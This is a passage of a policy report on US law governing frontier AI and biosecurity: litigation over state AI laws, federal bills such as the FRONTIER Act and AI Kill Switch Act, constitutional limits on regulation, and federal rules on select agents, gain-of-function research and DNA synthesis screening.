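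A policy statement can't preempt state law by itself. A judge would have to agree that a company can't obey the state law without deceiving its customers. Bullock doubts this even for Colorado's law, which prohibited only discrimination that was already unlawful and required extensive disclosure. The theory is weaker for the frontier laws, because a developer can publish a safety framework without making its model produce false output.

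### What has happened in court

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law before it took effect, relying on the First Amendment and the dormant Commerce Clause. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case. Its complaint argued instead that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered whether to suspend it.

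The court never had to decide, because on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement, which gave the administration much of what it wanted. The lawsuit may have helped, but Polis had long disliked the original law. Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's July proposal still targeted the original law.

In August the Justice Department backed xAI in another lawsuit, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). Neither lawsuit concerns catastrophic risk. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce any court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

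### The case for one national rule

The order is easier to defend as policy than as a way of preempting state law. Any administration may sue a state whose law it considers unconstitutional, and a national market works better with consistent rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a tech trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, cites online safety laws as an example of conflicting requirements, because they require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports his concern that small businesses would suffer most from such conflicts.

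That complaint is reasonable about AI law in general, but it fits frontier safety poorly. New York deliberately copied most of California's law, and the heaviest duties don't apply to small companies. Both states let their officials accept an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, if one is ever created. For now, a developer can meet both states' incident-reporting deadlines by following New York's.

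### What states cannot easily do

State officials generally can't see classified intelligence about who is trying to make biological weapons, or the federal government's secret research on how to stop them. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the federal government doesn't have to share intelligence in return. SB 53 also lets developers redact public documents to protect national security. California could therefore struggle to judge whether a developer's framework deals with the most likely threats.

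Differences between state laws could also become a real burden if many more states pass them. One state might require a particular biological test that another considers too dangerous to run. The more a state demands, the more vulnerable its law is to a challenge under *Pike*. A ban on releasing a model that failed a biological test could keep the model from people in every state. The state could answer that an epidemic would also spread beyond its borders, but no court has weighed those interests for an AI model.

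Congress could settle the matter by preempting the state laws, and states may give up frontier safety more readily than any other part of AI policy. On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee national and international risks while states govern the use of AI in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed his own AI safety bill, would also have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. If Congress accepted that division but imposed only weak duties on developers, they could have fewer binding obligations on biological risk than they do now.

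## What Congress would have to enact, and the bills before it

Congress could displace the state laws in a single sentence. It would need a longer text to put a federal agency in charge of frontier models, because the agency's lawyers would have to find in it everything that past administrations failed to find in older statutes. If Congress wants an agency to hold back a dangerous model and win in court, the statute should contain roughly the following:

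- a named regulator, preferably one with expertise in the danger
- express power over the development or release of models, since general words about safety may not satisfy the major questions doctrine
- a definition of the covered models that the regulator can update
- a standard for using the power, which answers the nondelegation objection and lets a court check individual decisions
- penalties, which an agency can't create for itself
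- a hearing for the developer, and review by a court
- money and staff

Courts don't require every item. They would uphold a statute that came with no money, but the regulator might be unable to carry it out. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the Securities and Exchange Commission wants to fine for fraud have a right to a jury. Congress would therefore be safer having the government sue for penalties than letting the agency impose them.

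A bill that imposes no binding duties needs to include much less. For example, a June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) relies on voluntary agreements to evaluate frontier systems. Several other bills would impose binding duties.

### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23, they and two more Republicans and two more Democrats introduced a narrower bill that grew out of it, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three groups by size, and larger developers must also meet the duties of smaller ones.

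| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an outside auditor every year |
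| Very large | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and license the verification organizations. This goes further than California's law, which lets developers choose their own safeguards.

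The verification organizations would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard is probably specific enough for the nondelegation doctrine but rather loose as a safety rule. A model that millions of people find useful could pass even if it had a real chance of helping someone start an epidemic. A developer whose model failed would not have to withhold it, but would have to tell the verification organization within 14 days how it will respond and send the Under Secretary a report within 30 days. The Under Secretary might try to use the minimum requirements to add a duty to withhold, but a court could well doubt that Congress had granted that power.

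The power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work like this:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger is too urgent.
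2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order based on a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for ten years. An administration with this power would not have to stretch the meaning of "allocate" or "export" to stop a release.

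The definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in the state laws, so it includes help with a biological weapon if that help isn't publicly available. The Secretary could suspend a model that guided novices through growing a pathogen, provided the risk was "present or impending". But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would not apply to a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

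The bill would also make this section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If a president used an export letter or the Defense Production Act for that purpose instead, the developer could sue, and the president would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, where Justice Jackson thought presidential power was weakest. The clause would give developers the transparent process that Anthropic asked for in June, but an administration could no longer fall back on improvised powers if the new ones had a gap. A president might still get around the clause by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign governments.

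The bill's most obvious gap for biosecurity is that, like the state laws, it leaves out most biological design tools. The Under Secretary could exempt developers by raising the threshold but could not lower it to cover a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. A 2024 bill in Congress at least mentioned models designed to produce biological outputs in its definition, but the Commerce Department could only recommend changes for Congress to make.

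*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the Under Secretary's office in one line of its definitions section, authorizes no money for it, and lets it charge fees only to cover the cost of registration. The June draft had given most of the office's work to CAISI, with $100 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. Under the July bill, an official with no existing staff would have 180 days to write rules for the whole system. Congress could fix this fairly easily by restoring the June provisions.

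### Review before release, or shutdown after an incident

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. None of the three bills had become law by early December.

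| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Commerce Department | Commerce Department writes the rules, NSA reviews the models | Department of Homeland Security |
| When the government can stop a model | When it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Before release, or before deployment after a substantial modification | After a covered incident |
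| Time limits | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | 30 days, plus a possible 30 more | Developers report incidents within 15 days |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to a licensing system. As MeriTalk describes it, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models and to information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer could generally release the model only after acting on the NSA's recommendations, but could release it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

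That exception protects developers from an understaffed agency, but it could also let a dangerous model through if the NSA has too few biologists. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His argument is fairly strong for biological weapons, because the most useful tests may depend on classified knowledge. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verification organizations for routine work, and some of them might struggle to get that knowledge.

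The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

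Shutting down an AI system that is attacking computer networks may end the attack, but a shutdown is much less useful against an epidemic. By the time the department could trace an outbreak to a chatbot, the virus would be spreading on its own, although a shutdown might stop the next attacker. The revenue test would also exempt a new model until it had earned enough money, and most design tools indefinitely.

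An older Senate bill, S. 2938, is more direct than any of these. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they met the bill's requirements, which include handing over information about the system's training and design. It would set fines of at least $1 million a day for violators and create an evaluation program in the Department of Energy, which has long experience with weapons research.

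### The dispute over preemption

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. States would keep their generally applicable laws, rules for companies that use AI, protections for children and control over their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

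The clause doesn't clearly cover those targets. California could argue that a law in force since January 2026 imposes nothing new, and a judge would have to decide how much weight to give the sponsors' summary. The clause would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety frameworks. If courts read "new" as the sponsors do, California might lose the power to enforce its framework rules up to a year before the federal ones began.

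Opponents had objected more strongly to the June draft, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. More than 200 state legislators, including 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove its preemption clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

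The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date. It won over some critics anyway. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that favors mandatory audits, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and praised its audit rules and narrower preemption.

On November 19, Trahan proposed making the federal act a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. According to Broadband Breakfast, her outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the act does and displace weaker ones, though she had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her proposal would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

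A federal floor would remove the risk that Congress replaces strong state laws with a weak federal one. But courts would have to decide whether a state law is stricter than the federal one, which is difficult when it is stricter in one way and weaker in another. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, while the FRONTIER Act gives them 72 hours. But California's heavier duties can apply to a company with $600 million in revenue that spends too little on AI to count as large under the federal bill.

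The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group that wants one national rule, was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. The association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, calculated on the group's own assumptions, so the figure is little help in deciding what to do about three frontier safety laws. Keith reports that Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts as they ordinarily do.

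Some developers have asked for federal rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2 and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week. The companies that signed the White House Accord, including Anthropic, were also open to legislation. These statements commit the companies to very little, since a developer can support regulation in general and still oppose any particular bill.

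Neither MeriTalk's account of the American AI Security Act nor Broadband Breakfast's account of the AI Kill Switch Act describes a preemption clause. Without one, most of the duties in the state laws would probably survive. Lieu says he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, which would set minimum standards that states could exceed.

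### Constitutional limits on Congress

A clear statute settles whether Congress granted a power, but a developer can still argue that the power violates the Bill of Rights.

A ban on publishing weights would face the First Amendment argument that defeated the encryption rules of the 1990s. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government would rely on *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which the appeals court in New York upheld an order barring a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges accepted that code can be speech, but thought the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Weights seem closer to the DVD program, since nobody reads them for their ideas, but the Supreme Court hasn't decided the question.

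Courts have decided even less about a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat them as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. Other judges may disagree, partly because users have their own right to receive information. Congress could make a rule on pathogens easier to defend by limiting it to help that isn't publicly available, since a ban on repeating published papers would look much more like censorship.

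Requiring developers to publish information can also raise free-speech problems. Governments can usually make companies disclose plain facts about their products, but in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed content such as hate speech. A developer might argue that its safety framework resembles those reports. The results of a pathogen test are closer to plain facts, and Congress could lower the legal risk further by having developers send them to an agency instead of publishing them.

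Review before release is the most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge. If releasing a model counts as speech, a 60-day NSA review might be too slow, although letting the developer release the model after a missed deadline would help the government's case. The FRONTIER Act would have trouble under the same test because it mostly keeps courts from reviewing a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one.

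Due process is probably a smaller obstacle. The government normally has to hear from a company before taking away something valuable, but in an emergency the hearing can come later. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld the suspension of an indicted bank president under a statute that gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The FRONTIER Act's timetable is faster. A developer could still object that the Secretary who issued the order also decides the outcome of the hearing, and that the developer may have to wait up to 45 days to take most objections to a judge.

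An NSA review might rest on secret evidence. In 2014 the appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to sell its wind farms. A developer could expect at least the same right, but it might never learn which biological test its model had failed.

Congress also can't do much to protect the regulator from the president. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Congress had allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Court had upheld that limit in 1935. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts left room for protection only if an agency "exercises no part of the executive power".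 An agency that licenses models or penalizes developers plainly exercises some of that power, so it wouldn't qualify.

The Court signaled that the Federal Reserve might be an exception because of its role in monetary policy, according to Business Report's *Supreme Court redefines presidential authority over independent agencies*. An AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same status. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency, but a president could now dismiss its leaders for enforcing the law too strictly.

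Congress can reduce this problem by giving some enforcement power to officials the president can't fire. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue developers that break its reporting, audit and verification rules. But a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put the state's case on hold, so an administration that sided with a developer could delay the state by filing its own suit and pursuing it slowly. State attorneys general also couldn't issue or enforce an emergency order.

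### The votes after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses on November 3, 2026. From January they will hold at least 259 House seats, against 173 counted for Republicans, and 56 Senate seats, against 44. The current bills expire when the old Congress ends on January 3, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

A simple majority can pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, even a united Democratic caucus would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. With every member present, overriding a veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators, so united Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

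Trump may well veto a strict bill. He has encouraged AI companies to police themselves and opposes anything that could hold the industry back, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). But in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in 2025 he ordered his advisers to draft a preemption bill. So he might accept some duties on developers in exchange for displacing state laws.

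Trahan's floor makes that bargain harder. It would win over Democrats such as Lieu but offer Trump and the trade groups much less of what they want. Trump is probably more likely to sign the original FRONTIER Act than the rewrite, which a Democratic House would be more likely to pass.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals ranging from testing led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology to a ban on artificial superintelligence. The ban is in a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would also pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it might take work away from them.

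Some Republicans support stronger rules. Republicans co-wrote all three main House bills, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has joined a Democrat on a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. This support is still well short of 11 Republican senators willing to override a president of their own party.

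Congress can discourage a veto by putting an AI provision in a bill that the president needs. Leaders of both parties in the House already support adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, and Congress could add a duty to test models for biological risks the same way. The president could still veto the defense bill, as Trump did in December 2020. Congress overrode that veto with the votes of many Republicans, mainly because the rest of the bill mattered so much to them.

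### Is Congress too slow and too clumsy?

The best argument against relying on Congress is that it may not act until the dangerous period has passed, or may pass a law that is worse than none. Congress has failed for years to agree on a general framework. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, said of a proposed three-year freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act suggests that even sympathetic, well-informed members can write a flawed bill, since its threshold can move in only one direction and the office it would create has no budget.

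Congress can move quickly when enough members are worried. In March 2024 the House passed the TikTok bill eight days after its introduction, and President Biden signed a version of it six weeks later. The bill had a narrow aim and addressed a threat from China, which made agreement easier. A short bill requiring developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons might have some of the same advantages, which a 269-page framework would lack.

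The alternatives to a statute are not always faster. The Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule under Biden, and export letters and voluntary agreements can end as quickly as they begin. A statute enacted in 2028 would still apply to models released in 2029, which may be more dangerous than today's.

Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write high-quality legislation. But Congress would have to pass a law to make a pause mandatory, so a pause would avoid the wait for legislation only if every important developer agreed to stop.

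Outside criticism improved the June draft. Within seven weeks, the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause and strengthened the audits. But they also removed the regulator's funding and hiring powers, so a second draft isn't automatically better. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, calls the bill "not perfect" but a step that could become law (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That is a reasonable defense of an act that adds duties and leaves other protections alone, because a later Congress can build on it and the worst result is probably some wasted effort.

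That argument is a weaker defense of the bill Subramanyam supported. The July text would displace state laws on catastrophic risk and bar the president from using other emergency powers, while giving the new regulator no money. If the regulator failed, developers could have fewer enforceable duties than before, and Congress might need years to fix this. Trahan's floor would leave stronger state laws in place if that happened. Congress could also delay the preemption and the exclusivity clause until the regulator had staff, a budget and final rules.

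## Which biosecurity rules already bind private companies

Congress has regulated some pathogens for decades. A private laboratory that wants to keep anthrax bacteria needs the government's permission, no matter who funds its work. Most other federal biosecurity rules are conditions on research funding, so they do not bind a company that takes none. The rules on DNA synthesis are still funding conditions, even after the White House rewrote them in November 2026. Congress has not passed a rule on what AI models may tell people about pathogens.

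### The select agent program

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection in Maryland. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud for what he had told the seller about his laboratory.

Congress responded with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to tell anyone. In 2002, the year after letters containing anthrax spores killed five people, Congress extended the rules to possession and use through the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act.

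HHS lists agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture lists those that threaten crops and livestock. There are roughly 60 of these "select agents", including the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the poison ricin. A laboratory that wants to work with one has to do the following:

1. It registers with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture, and names a responsible official, the agents, the rooms and everyone who will have access. The registration lasts up to three years.
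2. The FBI checks each of those people. The law bars fugitives, people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism, among others.
3. The laboratory writes security, safety and emergency plans, gets approval before each transfer, and reports any theft, loss or release immediately.
4. Federal inspectors can visit without warning and copy the records.

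The 2002 statute set civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organization, adjusted for inflation. Someone who knowingly keeps a select agent without registering can go to prison for up to five years, or up to ten if the law bars them from access. Officials can also suspend a registration, which may deter violations more than a fine. The CDC suspended select agent work at Texas A&M University in 2007 after the university failed to report that a researcher had caught brucellosis. The university paid $1 million the next year.

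Private laboratories have to comply because the duties apply to anyone who holds the agent, whether or not they receive a grant. Congress was using its power over commerce, which it could also use to regulate AI developers. It also named the danger, the agencies and the penalties, so the CDC has much firmer authority here than it had for its eviction ban, which relied on general language about preventing disease.

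The program's weakness is that it covers only the agents on its list. In December 2022, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, found an unlicensed private laboratory in a supposedly empty warehouse. Based on the sample labels, the CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including those that cause AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, but no select agents. The company did not have to register any of these 20 with the program. In 2023, a House committee complained that the CDC had refused to test the samples, and reported that one freezer was labeled "Ebola". If it held Ebola virus, which is a select agent, the company was breaking the law.

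### Why the list does not cover an AI model

The select agent statute covers biological agents and toxins, which are physical things, so HHS can add a newly discovered virus to the list but not a computer file. Anyone can download the genomes of many listed viruses from public databases without registering. A chatbot's instructions for growing one of those viruses and the weights of a biological design tool are also information, so the statute doesn't cover them either.

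The program covers some DNA and RNA. Its regulations treat genetic material as a listed virus if it can produce an infectious form of that virus, and they also cover working genes for listed toxins. A DNA supplier that made such a viral genome would need to register, even if it had never had a federal customer. But most shorter pieces of the same genome are unregulated, and a skilled customer could join them together.

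The program has more difficulty covering new pathogens. Modified forms of a listed agent generally stay on the list, but a dangerous virus made with a design tool from unlisted relatives would not be a select agent until HHS added it. HHS can do this quickly once officials know the virus exists. In November 2021, it added laboratory-made hybrids of the original SARS virus and the COVID-19 virus, with immediate effect.

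Someone who grows a listed agent without registering commits a crime, even if they were following a chatbot's instructions. The registration requirement helps prosecutors and may deter a careless company, but it probably won't deter a terrorist, who would have no intention of registering.

### Risky research and federal money

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Some of it helps scientists see which natural viruses to worry about, but an experiment could also create a pandemic virus that escapes or that someone copies. The federal government has regulated this work almost entirely as a funder.

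The Biden administration wrote a policy that was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. A day earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. They took more than fourteen months. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) describes the new policy, which is dated July 20, 2026, and prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It applies to any biological agent, listed or not, if the research could have one of several harmful outcomes and serious consequences for society. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

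These penalties are severe for a university but don't affect a company that relies on private investment. The policy does require institutions with federal funding to monitor some of the research they fund from other sources. That is an improvement, because moving an experiment to private money used to be a fairly easy way to avoid oversight. In 2022, Boston University scientists put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an older strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university said it had not needed to clear the experiments with the National Institutes of Health because it had paid for them itself.

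Computational research is mostly outside the policy, even if the government funds it. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, explains that the policy applies if computational work results in an agent that meets the definition. Work that stays on the computer is allowed unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. So a university group could probably use federal money to train a tool that designs more transmissible viruses, provided nobody made the viruses. There are good reasons to allow most computational biology, since it also produces vaccines and drugs, but a group that publishes a design tool can't know what its users will make with it. The White House has promised an interagency group to monitor AI and biology, but that promise is not yet a rule.

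### How DNA screening became a condition of funding

In 2002 scientists in New York built infectious poliovirus from DNA ordered by mail. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), suppliers took the first steps against misuse themselves, and private groups had developed screening software by the mid-2000s. HHS issued guidance in 2010 and replaced it in 2023 with its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. HHS took public comments on a draft of the new guidance, but suppliers did not have to follow the final version.

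In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how screening looked from inside a DNA company. If an order matches a known pathogen or toxin, a responsible supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make it. This costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning business away. A supplier that skips these checks may get the order instead.

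Section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 AI order, tried to use federal research funding to influence suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids. It directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a screening framework, and directed agencies that fund life sciences research to make their grant recipients buy only from suppliers that followed it. OSTP released the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. The announcement said the framework would "encourage" suppliers, and a supplier that ignored it broke no rule but risked losing its customers with federal life sciences grants.

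According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, buyers would probably have to start checking their suppliers on April 26, 2025. Suppliers could simply attest that they complied. At first, suppliers had to look for dangerous sequences in stretches of 200 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA. From October 13, 2026, they were supposed to check stretches of 50 and also catch sequences with dangerous functions, even if those sequences didn't resemble anything on a government list.

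The shorter length matters because the scientists who made poliovirus in 2002 started from pieces that averaged about 70 nucleotides. A supplier that screened only sequences of 200 nucleotides or more could have filled those orders without checking them.

Nine days after buyers were due to start checking, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. No new version appeared for fifteen months after that deadline. In September 2026, the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness, still told readers to wait for the new version. Outsiders disagreed about whether the old framework was in force. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* wrote that the administration had "nixed" it, but on October 2, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram,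 2026) warned suppliers that the old framework's stricter standard would begin in eleven days and that the promised guidance had not arrived.

Meanwhile, the White House had published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its biosecurity section proposed requiring every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and enforcing that rule instead of relying on attestation. It also proposed that suppliers share data about suspicious customers and that CAISI help build tests of the national security risks from AI models. The plan bound nobody outside the government, and its proposed screening rule would again cover only institutions that take federal money.

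### The November 2026 policy

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the replacement framework, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It will be in full force in October 2027, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats.

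Recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified "Adherent Suppliers". CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that HHS will coordinate with the Department of Agriculture to keep a public list of these suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and verify the companies or software that do the screening.

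| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks compliance | Mostly suppliers themselves | NIST verifies screeners and tests suppliers |
| Shortest sequence screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorized |
| Who must comply | Buyers with federal funds | Buyers with federal funds |

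Suppliers must also verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers face the same kind of penalties as under the gain-of-function policy, and NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A university will therefore have a strong reason to control what all its laboratories order.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, says that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress. Other experts quoted there found weaknesses. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said an attacker could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. This would take considerable skill, but someone able to build a virus from DNA would presumably have some. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins objected that the policy covers only new benchtop machines.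 It encourages manufacturers to buy back or trade in old ones but doesn't require this, so laboratories can keep using machines without such controls.

The policy also depends on NIST doing a lot of work quickly, but makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If NIST couldn't verify enough screeners, officials would have to choose between delaying the requirement and leaving researchers with few places to buy DNA.

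A privately funded buyer has no duty to use an approved supplier. Such a buyer will often be screened anyway, because a supplier that serves buyers with and without this duty may find it simpler to screen everyone. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to push foreign suppliers to screen too. These incentives could well work for large suppliers, but they give a small supplier that sells only to private companies no reason to start screening. Someone who expected to fail a check would go to a supplier like that.

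### What the order says about research without federal funding

In Section 5 of Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), Trump gave OSTP 180 days, until around the start of November 2025, to develop a strategy for privately funded research. The strategy had to govern, limit and track dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money, along with other privately funded research that could seriously harm society. It also had to include screening of DNA orders in privately funded settings. If officials lacked the authority for any of this, they were to send the president a legislative proposal by the same deadline.

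This is probably the clearest statement by any recent president that existing law may not be enough for biosecurity. He didn't tell HHS to write a rule for private laboratories, and he cited no statute that would have let it do so. But the order refers to "gaps" without specifying which powers are missing, so it isn't quite an admission that a particular rule would be unlawful.

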